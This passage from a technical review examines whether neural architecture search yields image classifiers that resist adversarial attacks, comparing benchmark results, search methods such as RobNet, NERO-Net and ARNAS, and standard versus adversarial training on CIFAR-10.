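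Jung and colleagues present their point about stacking as a first observation, and one of their own results complicates it. They started from the most accurate cell in the space and changed one operation at a time. Replacing the convolution between the two intermediate nodes with average pooling made the network more robust, even though it then had fewer weights and fewer convolutions.

### What a search for accuracy gives up after standard training

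They also ran several search algorithms on the space, guided either by clean accuracy or by accuracy under FGSM. One was local search, which repeatedly moves to a better design that differs in a single operation. Each search could look up at most 300 designs, and the table gives averages over 100 runs on CIFAR-10. All attacks had a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual size.

| Search and its guide | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square |
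|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local search, clean accuracy | 94.65% | 63.95% | 41.17% | 18.74% | 69.59% |
| Local search, FGSM accuracy | 93.86% | 69.10% | 48.27% | 23.18% | 69.47% |
| Random search, clean accuracy | 94.22% | 63.38% | 40.09% | 17.84% | 68.40% |
| Random search, FGSM accuracy | 93.57% | 67.25% | 46.15% | 20.93% | 68.44% |
| Best value in the space | 94.68% | 69.24% | 58.85% | 54.02% | 73.61% |

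Guiding local search by FGSM accuracy instead of clean accuracy lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on clean images but raised it by 7.1 points under PGD and 4.4 under APGD. Jung and colleagues conclude that robustness improved under all the attacks, but accuracy under Square Attack fell slightly. The gain is therefore limited to attacks that use gradients. This isn't strong evidence of gradient masking, because Square Attack is much weaker than APGD in this test, but a gain under both kinds of attack would have been more convincing.

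The bottom row combines results from different designs. Local search for clean accuracy almost always finds the most accurate design, and that design can't be the one that keeps 58.85% accuracy under PGD. Under APGD, the best design in the space scores more than 30 points higher than any design the searches returned. The table does not give that design's clean accuracy, so it could be a mediocre classifier whose answers are hard to change.

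The PGD column also overstates how robust these networks are. As Jung and colleagues describe it, their PGD pushes each image towards the class that the network rates least likely. That is harder than causing any misclassification, which may explain why accuracy under APGD is less than half as high at the same perturbation limit. The networks from the FGSM-guided search are more robust than the alternatives but not robust in any practical sense, since they misclassify about three quarters of the images under APGD even when each colour value changes by at most one brightness level.

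Still, design clearly accounts for some of the differences in robustness at this budget. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper, 2023) combined 15 scores that require no training to predict the CIFAR-10 results of held-out designs. The predictions explained 97% of the variation in clean accuracy and 65% of the variation in PGD accuracy at 1/255.

### Training every design against attacks

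*Robust NAS under adversarial training* introduces a second benchmark, NAS-RobBench-201. The researchers trained all 6,466 designs on images altered by seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. They trained each design on the same three datasets, with three random seeds per dataset, for a total of about 58,000 runs and 107,000 GPU hours. They then attacked the networks with FGSM and 20-step PGD at budgets of 3/255 and 8/255, and with AutoAttack at 8/255.

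Architecture still made a large difference, with accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 ranging from about 40% to 70% across most of the space. But much of that range comes from designs that nobody would choose. The researchers grouped the designs by the number of connections set to "zero" and reported the most robust design in each group.

| Connections set to "zero" | Clean | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
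|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.46% | 69.24% | 48.26% |
| 1 | 79.28% | 68.74% | 47.98% |
| 2 | 78.42% | 67.79% | 47.11% |
| 3 | 74.56% | 64.72% | 44.42% |
| 4 | 53.20% | 45.28% | 31.91% |

With two of its six connections removed, a well-chosen cell can lose only about one point of robust accuracy. With four removed, it loses 16 points of robust accuracy and 26 points of clean accuracy. One possible reason is that a convolution with a skip connection around it needs at least three connections in this search space. A cell with only two connections can't include this structure, and stacks of convolutions without skip connections are hard to train.

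The ten most robust designs on CIFAR-10 support this reading. They have 3-by-3 convolutions on most connections and usually a skip connection from the input to the output, much like a ResNet block. Skip connections appear in these designs even though they are a suspected cause of vulnerability after standard training. The ten best designs in the data from Jung and colleagues look noticeably different from these.

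The researchers also tested the five designs in the table for masked gradients. PGD was at least as effective as Square Attack against four of them. The sparsest design kept 44.27% accuracy under Square Attack and 45.28% under PGD, which is a mild sign of masking. PGD reduced the accuracy of all five to zero once the budget was large enough. Popovic and colleagues warned that passing such checks doesn't prove that gradients are sound. Still, none of these results suggests that masking inflates the scores of the best designs.

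### Which designs rank highest?

To compare the two benchmarks, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between design $i$'s positions in the two rankings and $n$ is the number of designs, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

when there are no ties. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give a value near 0. Suppose that the most accurate of five networks comes fourth under attack, the next three each move up one place, and the last stays last. The squared differences are 9, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so $\rho = 1 - 72/120 = 0.4$.

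The table shows the correlations for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for every attack.

| Ranking by | Correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training | Correlation with PGD accuracy after standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after standard training | 0.970 | 0.322 |
| FGSM accuracy after standard training | 0.937 | 0.487 |
| PGD accuracy after standard training | 0.382 | 1.000 |
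| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 | 0.313 |

Clean accuracy predicts which designs will be robust after adversarial training (correlation 0.97) much better than robustness after standard training does (0.38). *Robust NAS under adversarial training* bases its warning against judging designs by their robustness after standard training on the weaker correlation.

The older data may partly explain the low figure. Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, point out that strong attacks can reduce these networks' accuracy to almost zero, which makes the results uninformative. If one network keeps 0.3% accuracy and another 0.1%, their ranking depends largely on luck.

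Two other results support this explanation. Jung and colleagues found that rankings under FGSM agreed to some extent across the three datasets, but under the stronger attacks the agreement was close to zero or negative. After adversarial training, the rankings agreed closely. FGSM also leaves more accuracy by which to rank the networks, and its ranking after standard training correlates at 0.94 with PGD accuracy after adversarial training. Both benchmarks are public, so anyone could check the explanation using the older one's PGD results at 1/255. If those results also correlated weakly with PGD accuracy after adversarial training, the two kinds of robustness would depend on different features of a design.

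The correlation of 0.97 also needs careful interpretation, because the goal of a search is to find the best designs. If the clean and robust rankings of 6,466 designs matched except that the top 1,000 were in reverse order, the correlation would still be 0.993, but the most accurate design would rank 1,000th for robustness. The space also contains many poor designs, which are easy to tell from good ones on any measure. The researchers report that the clean and robust rankings agree well for the weaker designs but less well near the top.

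### Does searching for accuracy still find robust networks?

Running searches on the benchmark is a more direct test of agreement at the top. The researchers gave each algorithm, including regularised evolution, 150 lookups on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results of 100 runs.

| Search and its guide | Clean | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local search, clean accuracy | 79.6% | 69.2% | 47.8% |
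| Local search, PGD accuracy | 79.4% | 68.9% | 48.1% |
| Regularised evolution, clean accuracy | 79.1% | 68.8% | 47.6% |
| Regularised evolution, PGD accuracy | 78.9% | 68.6% | 47.8% |
| Random search, clean accuracy | 77.9% | 67.6% | 47.0% |
| Random search, PGD accuracy | 77.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% |
| Design with the best average robust accuracy | 79.4% | 69.2% | 48.2% |

At a budget of 8/255, local search reached 47.8% accuracy under PGD when guided only by clean accuracy and 48.1% when guided by PGD accuracy, a difference of about 30 of the 10,000 test images. At 3/255, the search guided by clean accuracy did slightly better. The 8/255 result supports the conclusion of *Robust NAS under adversarial training* that searching by robust accuracy finds more robust designs, but the gain is very small.

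The choice of search algorithm made a bigger difference, though not a large one. The best of 150 randomly drawn designs ranks about 43rd of 6,466 on average. Random search by PGD accuracy fell 1.1 points short of the best design, so moving from around 43rd place to first gains about one point.

In this space, searching for accuracy does not produce fragile networks if adversarial training follows. With standard training, however, the search for accuracy scored seven points lower under PGD at 1/255 than an FGSM-guided search. Even so, accurate designs are not generally more fragile than inaccurate ones after standard training, as clean and PGD accuracy have a weak positive correlation of 0.32. Local search also found designs that were both more accurate and slightly more robust than those from random search. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness appears mainly among the most accurate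 designs, where giving up a little clean accuracy gains several points of robustness.

"Clean accuracy" in the last table means accuracy on unmodified images *after adversarial training*, because the benchmark contains only adversarially trained networks. An ordinary search would use accuracy after standard training, which takes much less compute to measure. The 0.97 correlation suggests that such a search would also do well, but these experiments don't test this directly.

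The results also leave largely untested the explanation by Pang and colleagues, who blame searches that score candidates before training has finished. The searches here used the results of completed training. NAS-Bench-201 cells can also differ less in depth than DARTS cells, because their longest path has only three connections, compared with five in a DARTS cell.

Adversarial training was also short, at 50 passes through the data. *TRNAS* (2025), a paper on a newer search method, used 120 passes to train its final networks for CIFAR-10. Designs that learn quickly may therefore have an advantage in the benchmark on both clean and attacked images, which would make the two rankings agree more closely than they would after longer training. The space contains no transformers, and its cells all sit in the same fixed outline, so the results don't show the effect of changing a network's overall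 depth or width.

### When DARTS finds no convolutions

DARTS performed far worse than the searches above. According to the appendix of *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, the design DARTS found in this space had 33.2% clean accuracy and 21.3% under PGD at 8/255. AdvRush, which favours a smooth loss around the input, reached 58.7% and 33.0%.

This is weaker evidence that DARTS finds fragile networks than it seems. Dong and Yang had already shown that in this search space, DARTS quickly settles on a cell made entirely of skip connections. Only the fixed layers outside the cells can then learn, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 54.30% even after standard training. They suspect the cause is DARTS's settings, which its inventors chose for a different search space. The appendix results come from the same software library, so the same collapse probably explains them.

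The accuracies fit this explanation. Under PGD, the DARTS network kept 64% of its clean accuracy, compared with 61% for the most robust design in the benchmark. Its low robust accuracy therefore comes from being a poor classifier in general, and it shows no sign of a special weakness to attack. AdvRush kept 56%. It builds on DARTS, so it may have had a similar problem, although its higher clean accuracy means it found a different cell.

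Both methods do far better in the search space they were designed for, so their scores here are a poor guide to their performance there. Their failure still shows that a gradient-based search may never find the good designs, even in a space where random search finds them easily. Lookups of finished results can't reveal this risk.

### A benchmark for newer searches

Later researchers have used NAS-RobBench-201 to compare new search methods, and the review *HERCULES* (2026) describes it as a common evaluation framework for future work. *TRNAS* gives the broadest comparison. Its own search method reached 48.1% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, matching the best design in the benchmark to within the variation between random seeds. SWAP, designed for ordinary accuracy, reached 47.2%. Feng and colleagues' method and LRNAS, both designed for robustness, reached 47.0% and 44.3%.

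Random search guided by clean accuracy had also reached 47.0%, with only 150 lookups. The comparison somewhat favors random search, because each lookup gives the result of a full adversarial training run, while several of the newer methods use formulas that need no training. Without the benchmark, random search would have had to train 150 networks against attacks. Still, a method designed to find robust architectures should at least match it. Because the best designs perform so similarly, the benchmark can show that a search has failed but can hardly distinguish between good searches.

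## Can a search find networks that resist attack without adversarial training?

Adversarial training lifted the best NAS-Bench-201 designs to about 48% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255, while networks with standard training score almost zero. Even so, some researchers want networks that resist attack without adversarial training, because it is slow and usually lowers clean accuracy. Devaguptapu and colleagues also point out that if a search trains its whole supernet on adversarial examples, it becomes harder to tell how much of the final robustness comes from the architecture. Vargas and Kotyan (2019), in *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks*, add that adversarial training prepares a network mainly for the kind of attack it has seen. They tried to find inherently robust networks by making accuracy under attack part of the search objective.

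### Scoring candidates on stored examples

Vargas and Kotyan evolved networks in a deliberately wide search space that lets convolutions alternate with fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. A candidate's fitness is its clean accuracy plus its accuracy on 2,812 stored adversarial examples. Attacking every candidate afresh would have been too slow, so the researchers attacked four other classifiers once (a ResNet, a CapsNet and two defended versions of ResNet) and kept the images that fooled them. About 59% of the stored examples change at most ten pixels by any amount, and the rest change each pixel by at most ten brightness levels.

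The best evolved network misclassified 18% of clean images and 42% of the stored examples. Using the same kind of fitness score, two existing search methods, DeepArchitect and SMASH, produced networks that misclassified 75% and 82% of the stored examples. Vargas and Kotyan call their network inherently robust and compare it to the best defences, but they never attacked it directly.

An adversarial example exploits the network it was made for, and a different network may classify it correctly just because it is different. Wu and colleagues found that images made on ResNet-152 fooled Inception V3 only 26.6% of the time. By this measure, Inception V3 would seem about 73% robust, although it is an ordinary network with no defence. The search can therefore succeed by finding networks unlike the four used to make its adversarial examples. The winning network did have an unusual design, with fully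 connected layers between its convolutions.

In *RoCo-NAS* (2021), Geraeinejad, Sinaei and colleagues used the same shortcut, with 9,791 stored examples that fooled DenseNet, LeNet, ResNet or VGG-16. Their search builds on NSGA-Net and tries to reduce errors on clean images, errors on the stored examples and the amount of computation together. For comparison, they ran the same search without the stored examples.

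Of the networks that needed the least computation in each search, the one from the robust search classified 82.2% of the stored examples correctly and the one from the ordinary search 75.8%. But the network from the robust search was also three points more accurate on clean images, and the top networks from that search were up to eight times as large. Across the five networks from each search that needed the least computation, the gap on the stored examples was only 2.4 points. These scores also depend heavily on which examples are stored. The network that Vargas and Kotyan evolved for robustness classified only 58% of their examples correctly, which is lower than the 75.8% from the ordinary search here.

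Geraeinejad and colleagues also attacked their finished networks directly. They compared one network from each search, both with about 3 million parameters. Under PGD, the network from the robust search kept 56.6% accuracy and the other kept 51.0%. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that causes a misclassification, they kept 33.8% and 26.6%. So selecting on stored examples may help a little against direct attacks too. But this is only one pair of networks, and the researchers call their version of PGD weak. Its stated budget is 1, presumably one brightness level out of 255.

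Liu and Jin (2021), in *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks*, argue that nobody can know in advance which attack a network will face. Their search scores each candidate on one attack drawn at random from five. But they then used adversarial training on the selected networks, so their results don't isolate the effect of architecture. Wang, Liao and Liu (2026), in *ResNet-GA*, instead adapt the blocks of a ResNet to each dataset and attack type. This is useful only if the designer knows which attack to expect.

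### Several small networks instead of one

Devaguptapu and colleagues also criticised the use of stored examples to measure robustness. They improved on DARTS without running a search by building an ensemble of small networks with randomly chosen cells, for example three networks of 12, 6 and 2 cells. They attacked the whole ensemble as one network.

The ensemble kept 21.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD, about three times as much as DARTS but less than ResNet-18. Its results also varied much less between runs than those of single networks with random cells. AutoPGD reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 20.8%, but it also follows gradients, so this result doesn't rule out that combining the outputs made the gradient less useful to an attacker.

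To weigh robustness against clean accuracy, Devaguptapu and colleagues introduced the harmonic robustness score,

$$HRS = \frac{2CA}{C + A},$$

where $C$ is clean accuracy and $A$ is accuracy under attack. Unlike an ordinary average, this score is low if either number is low. DARTS averages 52% over its clean and PGD accuracies, but its harmonic score is 13. The ensemble scores 35 and ResNet-18 scores 39. A weighted version lets the user decide which kind of accuracy matters more.

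### How NERO-Net evolves a network

NERO-Net, a 2026 search method by Valentim and colleagues, is built around a weighted score of this kind. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, survey several evolutionary searches that reward accuracy under attack. They describe NERO-Net as explicitly looking for robustness in the architecture, with no adversarial training during the search.

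A run starts from an NSGA-Net architecture and mutated copies of it. In each generation, the best network produces four mutated children, and the best of the five becomes the next parent. Mutations can add, copy or remove layers and change the connections between them. Unlike DARTS, the search does not fix the network's overall outline in advance. Each child trains on ordinary images for 10 to 30 minutes and is then scored on 3,500 other images. Valentim and colleagues made five runs of 100 generations, with 400 candidates in each run.

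Mutations can also change the optimiser and learning rate, so scores during the search don't depend on architecture alone. The effect could be large, since Tang and colleagues nearly doubled one network's score under PGD by changing only the optimiser.

The fitness formula is

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C A}{C + \beta^2 A}.$$

Here $A$ is the share of correctly classified images that the network still gets right under FGSM at 8/255. Valentim and colleagues set $\beta = 4$, which gives clean accuracy 16 times the weight of $A$ in the harmonic average. (In the weighted score that Devaguptapu and colleagues proposed, a larger $\beta$ favours accuracy under attack instead.)

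A network with 90% clean accuracy and 10% accuracy under FGSM has a fitness of 0.61. One with 80% and 40% has a fitness of 0.76, so the search ranks it higher. Raising its FGSM accuracy from 40% to 60% would add only 0.03. The formula heavily penalises networks that fail almost completely under FGSM, but above that level it rewards gains in clean accuracy more than gains in FGSM accuracy.

Counting $A$ only over correctly classified images can reward a network that gives every image the same label. A network that labels every CIFAR-10 image a ship is right 10% of the time, and no attack can change its answer, so its $A$ is 100%. With equal weights, it would score 0.18, the same as a network with 90% clean accuracy and 10% under FGSM. Valentim and colleagues found such networks in preliminary experiments, so they now penalise any candidate that gives the same answer for more than 90% of the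 images.

The search also has a warm-up period in which fitness is clean accuracy alone. The score includes FGSM only once the population's average fitness reaches 80%, which took as long as 29 generations in one run. This gives the search working classifiers before it starts to select for resistance to attack.

Valentim and colleagues chose FGSM even though they expected it to overstate robustness. It takes little compute, and they expected a stronger attack to reduce accuracy to almost zero for nearly every candidate given standard training. The fitness scores would then also be close to zero, leaving the search no way to choose between candidates.

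The search succeeded by its own measure, raising accuracy under FGSM by more than 18 percentage points between the early and late generations. The best candidate had 87.5% clean accuracy and 33.3% accuracy under FGSM, for a fitness of 0.798.

### The winner under stronger attacks

Most of the leading candidates had reached the 30-minute training limit, after an average of about 50 passes through the data. Valentim and colleagues therefore retrained the winner on ordinary images for 350 passes, and trained the original NSGA-Net architecture the same way. They also trained both architectures adversarially, and repeated every training run with ten random seeds. The percentages in the table below, except those in the first row, count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

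| Attack on CIFAR-10 | NSGA-Net, standard training | NERO-Net, standard training | NSGA-Net, adversarial training | NERO-Net, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 95.55% | 93.47% | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 39.73% | 47.88% | 64.93% | 60.09% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | 0.00% | 0.13% | 50.75% | 44.69% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | not reported | not reported | 47.13% | 40.40% |
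| One step, L2 budget of 0.5 | 54.99% | 58.35% | 76.25% | 77.88% |
| PGD, 20 steps, L2 budget of 0.5 | 0.28% | 8.69% | 64.45% | 72.83% |
| Two attacks from AutoAttack, L2 budget of 0.5 | not reported | not reported | 60.79% | 70.98% |

After standard training, NERO-Net's accuracy under FGSM is eight points higher than the other network's, but 20 steps of PGD reduce the accuracy of both to almost zero. Valentim and colleagues say that calling their network robust would be misleading.

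Even the gain under FGSM is less impressive than it looks. Over all test images, NERO-Net kept 44.8% accuracy and NSGA-Net 38.0%. In their 2022 assessment, Valentim and colleagues had tested another NSGA-Net network, with searched cells and only 2 million parameters, which kept 52.1% under FGSM at the same budget although its search hadn't targeted robustness. That network had extra data augmentation and other training aids, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that a network can score well under FGSM without a search for robustness.

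After adversarial training, NERO-Net falls behind the architecture it started from. It keeps 40.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.1% for NSGA-Net. Over all test images, the figures are 34.0% and about 40%.

Valentim and colleagues suggest two reasons. NERO-Net may need more data and training time because it has 26.7 million parameters, compared with NSGA-Net's 3.4 million. They also used the same adversarial training recipe for both networks to make the comparison fair, and that recipe may suit small networks better. In their preliminary experiments with standard training, evolving the training settings noticeably changed the same architecture's accuracy under attack.

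The recipe could well matter, but size alone is not a convincing reason. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide ResNet against PGD, and it kept 45.8% accuracy over all test images under a 20-step attack at the same budget, compared with about 37.6% for NERO-Net and about 43.1% for NSGA-Net. Wide ResNets are usually larger than NERO-Net, and the one in the 2022 assessment had 36.5 million parameters.

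NERO-Net does better under the L2 attacks, which limit the overall size of the change to an image. After adversarial training, it leads by ten points under the two gradient attacks from AutoAttack, even though the search never used an L2 attack. Valentim and colleagues see this as resistance to several kinds of threat, but NERO-Net may just be more robust to smaller changes. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by only about 2.3/255. Testing both networks at an ordinary budget of 2/255 would help to separate the two explanations.

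After standard training, the 8.7% under L2 PGD resembles DENSER's unexplained 18.1% under a similar attack. NERO-Net extends DENSER, and both search spaces allow several fully connected layers before the output. These layers might contribute, but nobody has tested this. Masking is another possible explanation, as it is for DENSER.

### FGSM as a search target

An evolutionary search keeps whatever raises the score, including a misleading gradient at the original image, which defeats FGSM but not a more persistent attack. The NSGA-Net architecture that seeded NERO-Net already had this weakness, though Valentim and colleagues chose it partly because it seemed to resist simple attacks. In the 2022 assessment, it kept 35.1% accuracy under ordinary FGSM but only 9.3% when the attack was allowed ten random starting points.

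Yet on NAS-Bench-201, guiding a search by FGSM accuracy also raised PGD accuracy at a budget of 1/255. The benchmark fixes most of the network and offers few designs, so there may be fewer ways to do well against FGSM but not PGD. The budget was also an eighth of the one used for NERO-Net. Valentim and colleagues report no PGD results at budgets below 8/255, and at 8/255 the accuracies after standard training are too close to zero to show whether the search helped against PGD. The search may still have made the network more resistant to very small changes.

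A search could instead score candidates by PGD, with a perturbation budget small enough for good designs to keep some accuracy. Each evaluation would then need many gradients instead of one, although training the candidates would still take much of the time. The search might still be difficult, because small changes to a design affected accuracy under attack less predictably than clean accuracy. Even if it succeeded, the network it found might not be a good starting point for adversarial training. Valentim and colleagues leave open whether the same architectures do best under both standard and adversarial training, and on NAS-Bench-201 the PGD rankings after the two kinds of training agreed only weakly.

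## How does a search that uses adversarial training work?

The simplest way to combine a search with adversarial training is to search for an accurate network as usual and then train it on attacked images. More complex methods use attacks during the search itself, so a candidate's score depends on how robust it becomes through adversarial training. Few researchers can afford the computing needed to train thousands of candidates this way. *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (2022) describes the choice of architecture as a complement to adversarial training, not a replacement for it.

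### Search first, adversarial training afterwards

In the tests by Pang and colleagues, this brought DARTS roughly level with hand-designed networks, but DrNAS still did worse than they did. The team concludes that this remedy may not work for every searched network. They suspect the outcome depends on how densely a cell is connected, how many convolutions it has and how large it is.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Architecture Dilation for Adversarial Robustness*, report results for the same approach on CIFAR-10, using 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. After adversarial training, AmoebaNet was 39.5% accurate under attack, PC-DARTS 41.9%, DARTS 44.9% and NASNet 48.0%. A wide ResNet reached 45.8%, compared with 0.00% after standard training. Most of the robustness therefore comes from the training, but accuracy still varies by 8.5 points among the searched networks.

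The details of the training matter too. Ou, Feng and Sun (2024), in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, also trained DARTS against seven-step PGD, but its accuracy under the same attack was 50.5%, 5.5 points higher than in the other paper. Many of the gains reported for robust searches are smaller than that, so comparisons between papers are weak evidence that one search is better than another.

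### An early search with attacks in the reward

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) used reinforcement learning to search for robust cells. Each candidate trained for ten passes through 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, with half of the images in every batch attacked. Its reward was its accuracy on separate images attacked with FGSM at 8/255. The researchers then enlarged the best candidate and trained it for 100 passes.

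One run used PGD as the training attack, and its winning network had 50.1% accuracy under PGD and 93.2% on clean images. The wide ResNet of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% and 87.3%, but it was trained only on attacked images, which may explain its lower clean accuracy. Compared with the winner of an ordinary search, which is a more useful baseline, the robust search's winner had 17% higher accuracy under PGD and fewer parameters (3.5 million instead of 4.9 million).

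In the other run, which used a one-step training attack, the researchers recorded results for 9,360 candidates. Robust accuracy rose strongly with clean accuracy but only weakly with size. But even among candidates with more than 85% clean accuracy, accuracy under FGSM varied by 22 percentage points. Adversarially trained networks from NAS-Bench-201 later showed a similar pattern.

The winning cell in that run was deeper and narrower than the cells earlier searches had found for clean accuracy. This complicates the explanation that searches choose wide, shallow cells because they score candidates too early. This search also scored candidates early, after only ten passes, but its reward included an attack.

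### RobNet, step by step

In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) used a supernet to avoid training each candidate from scratch. Their cell has 14 possible connections, like the DARTS cell, but each connection can have only a 3-by-3 separable convolution (which has fewer weights than a standard convolution), a skip connection, both or neither. These 28 yes-or-no choices give about 270 million possible cells.

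For each batch of training images, the algorithm picks a random candidate architecture from the supernet, attacks the images with seven-step PGD aimed at that candidate, and updates the candidate's weights on the attacked images. The next batch goes to a different random candidate that shares many of the same weights, so the attacks are not all aimed at a single architecture.

After training the supernet, Guo and colleagues drew 1,000 random candidates and gave each one its weights from the supernet. They fine-tuned each candidate with three more passes of adversarial training and then attacked it with PGD on validation images. The fine-tuning improved robust accuracy considerably, because the shared weights had been a compromise between all the candidates. Fine-tuning all 1,000 took 3,000 passes through the data, as many as training 15 networks for the usual 200 passes each. Training them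 all from scratch would have taken 200,000 passes.

### Dense cells and direct convolutions

The candidates kept 50.3% accuracy on average, but some did far worse. To find out why, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each of the 28 choices, to the best 300 and the worst 300 cells. It sorted 98.7% of them into the correct group. The pattern is real, because a classifier with only 28 inputs could not do nearly as well on 600 randomly labeled cells. However, leaving out the middle 400 cells made the task easier.

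Nearly all the weights were positive, meaning that almost any added operation went with higher robustness. Guo and colleagues express this as density,

$$D = \frac{\text{connections present}}{\text{connections possible}}.$$

If each operation counts as a connection, a cell with 14 of the 28 possible connections has a density of 0.5. Density and robust accuracy were strongly correlated. But denser cells also tend to have more convolutions, and therefore more weights and computation, so their higher robust accuracy may be partly due to their size.

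A second analysis controls for size better. Guo and colleagues drew 100 cells for each of three budgets: fewer than 7 convolutions, 8 to 10, and more than 11. They then measured the share of convolutions on "direct" connections, which join neighbouring nodes. Cells with a larger share were more robust with a small or medium budget, but there was no clear effect with a large one.

Convolutions on direct connections form a chain, so this amounts to a preference for deeper cells. It agrees with the earlier results for deeper DARTS cells and stacked convolutions in NAS-Bench-201, although those studies used different search spaces and standard training.

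### Filtering candidates by their features

Guo and colleagues then let every cell in the network have its own structure. Two cells alone allow about $7 \times 10^{16}$ combinations, so they needed a quick way to discard poor candidates. For each cell they computed the matrix

$$G = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{s,t} F^{in}_{s,t}\,\big(F^{out}_{s,t}\big)^{\top},$$

where $F^{in}_{s,t}$ and $F^{out}_{s,t}$ list the channel values at position $(s,t)$ of the feature maps entering and leaving the cell, and $h$ and $w$ are the height and width. Each entry measures how strongly one input channel and one output channel are active in the same places.

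If an input channel has values 1 and 0 at two positions and an output channel has values 2 and 0, their matrix entry is (1 × 2 + 0 × 0)/2 = 1. If an attack changes the output values to 0 and 2, the entry falls to 0, and the squared distance between the clean and attacked matrices is 1. In tests on 50 networks, a larger distance in the later cells correlated with a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy.

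The researchers drew 300 networks from the supernet and rejected those whose average distance over the last ten cells was above 0.006. They fine-tuned the remaining 68 and kept the most robust one, which they called RobNet-free. The filter eliminated about 700 of 900 fine-tuning passes.

However, a network can have a small gap between clean and robust accuracy and still not be robust. A network with 30% clean accuracy and 28% robust accuracy has a smaller gap than one with 85% and 53%. The final attack would rule out the first network, but the filter might already have discarded the second. Fine-tuning some of the 232 rejected networks would show how often the filter discards good ones.

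The table gives CIFAR-10 results at a perturbation budget of 8/255 for networks that were all trained with seven-step PGD. RobNet-small and RobNet-large repeat one cell, and RobNet-large-v2 is a wider and deeper version of RobNet-large.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 78.38% | 45.10% |
| Wide ResNet | 36.5 | 86.43% | 46.90% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 | 82.72% | 47.46% |
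| RobNet-small | 4.4 | 78.05% | 48.07% |
| RobNet-large | 6.9 | 78.57% | 49.24% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.4 | 85.69% | 50.26% |
| RobNet-free | 5.5 | 82.79% | 52.57% |

RobNet-free leads DenseNet-121 by 5.1 points, with almost the same clean accuracy and fewer parameters. Enlarging RobNet-large almost fivefold adds only one point, so letting the cells differ seems more effective than adding weights. On other datasets, RobNet-free's lead over ResNet-50 ranges from 8.4 points on SVHN (photographed house numbers) to less than 2 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

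### ARNAS and the common descent direction

ARNAS, the method of Ou and colleagues, also lets the structure change with depth, but only once. A DARTS network has three stages, separated by two cells that shrink the feature map, and it uses the same ordinary cell in all three. ARNAS searches for one ordinary cell for the first two stages and another for the last. It also doubles the number of channels only at the first shrinking cell, instead of at both, so the ratio between the stages is 1-2-2 rather than the usual 1-2-4.

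The search alternates between updating the network's weights and updating the operation scores, as DARTS does. It trains the weights on images attacked with seven-step PGD, and updates the scores to reduce both the clean and the adversarial loss on the validation images. Earlier methods added the two losses with a fixed coefficient, which can produce an update that lowers one and raises the other.

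ARNAS instead recomputes the balance at every step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the scores, and $h$ the gradient of the adversarial loss. The method combines them as

$$v = \gamma g + (1-\gamma)h, \quad \text{where } \gamma = \frac{(h-g)\cdot h}{\|g-h\|^2},$$

and sets $\gamma$ to 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. This makes $v$ the shortest vector on the line between $g$ and $h$. The search then moves the scores in the direction opposite to $v$.

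Suppose that there are only two scores, with $g = (3, 1)$ and $h = (-1, 1)$. Lowering the first score reduces the clean loss but increases the adversarial one, while lowering the second reduces both. The formula gives

$$\gamma = \frac{(-4, 0)\cdot(-1, 1)}{16} = 0.25, \qquad v = 0.25\,(3,1) + 0.75\,(-1,1) = (0, 1).$$

The search therefore leaves the first score unchanged and lowers the second. Both losses fall at the same rate because $g \cdot v = 1$ and $h \cdot v = 1$. Adding the gradients instead gives (2, 2). A step against that vector lowers the clean loss quickly, since $g \cdot (2,2) = 8$, but does not change the adversarial loss, since $h \cdot (2,2) = 0$. If the two gradients are exactly opposed, $v$ is zero and the update stops.

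Ou and colleagues multiply the adversarial loss by 0.1 before this calculation. This emphasises the adversarial loss, although a small coefficient would play it down in a fixed sum. When $\gamma$ is strictly between 0 and 1, both *scaled* losses fall at the same rate, so the original adversarial loss falls ten times as fast as the clean one. The guarantee applies only to small steps along $v$ itself. ARNAS uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each score separately, so a real update could still raise one of the losses.

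The update's practical benefit looks small. In the same search space, the search found a network with 85.04% clean accuracy using a fixed sum and one with 85.92% using the full method. Ou and colleagues report that the full method also improved robust accuracy.

### Do early and late cells need different structures?

Ou and colleagues ran the search four times and examined the ten best architectures from each run. The cells in the first two stages used mostly separable convolutions, with a few skip connections. The cells in the last stage had no skip connections and used mostly dilated convolutions, which spread a filter's weights over a wider area by leaving gaps between them. The researchers conclude that accurate and robust networks need different structures near the input than near the output.

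They also tried other arrangements, with 20-step PGD as the attack.

| Where the cell differs | Channel ratio | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
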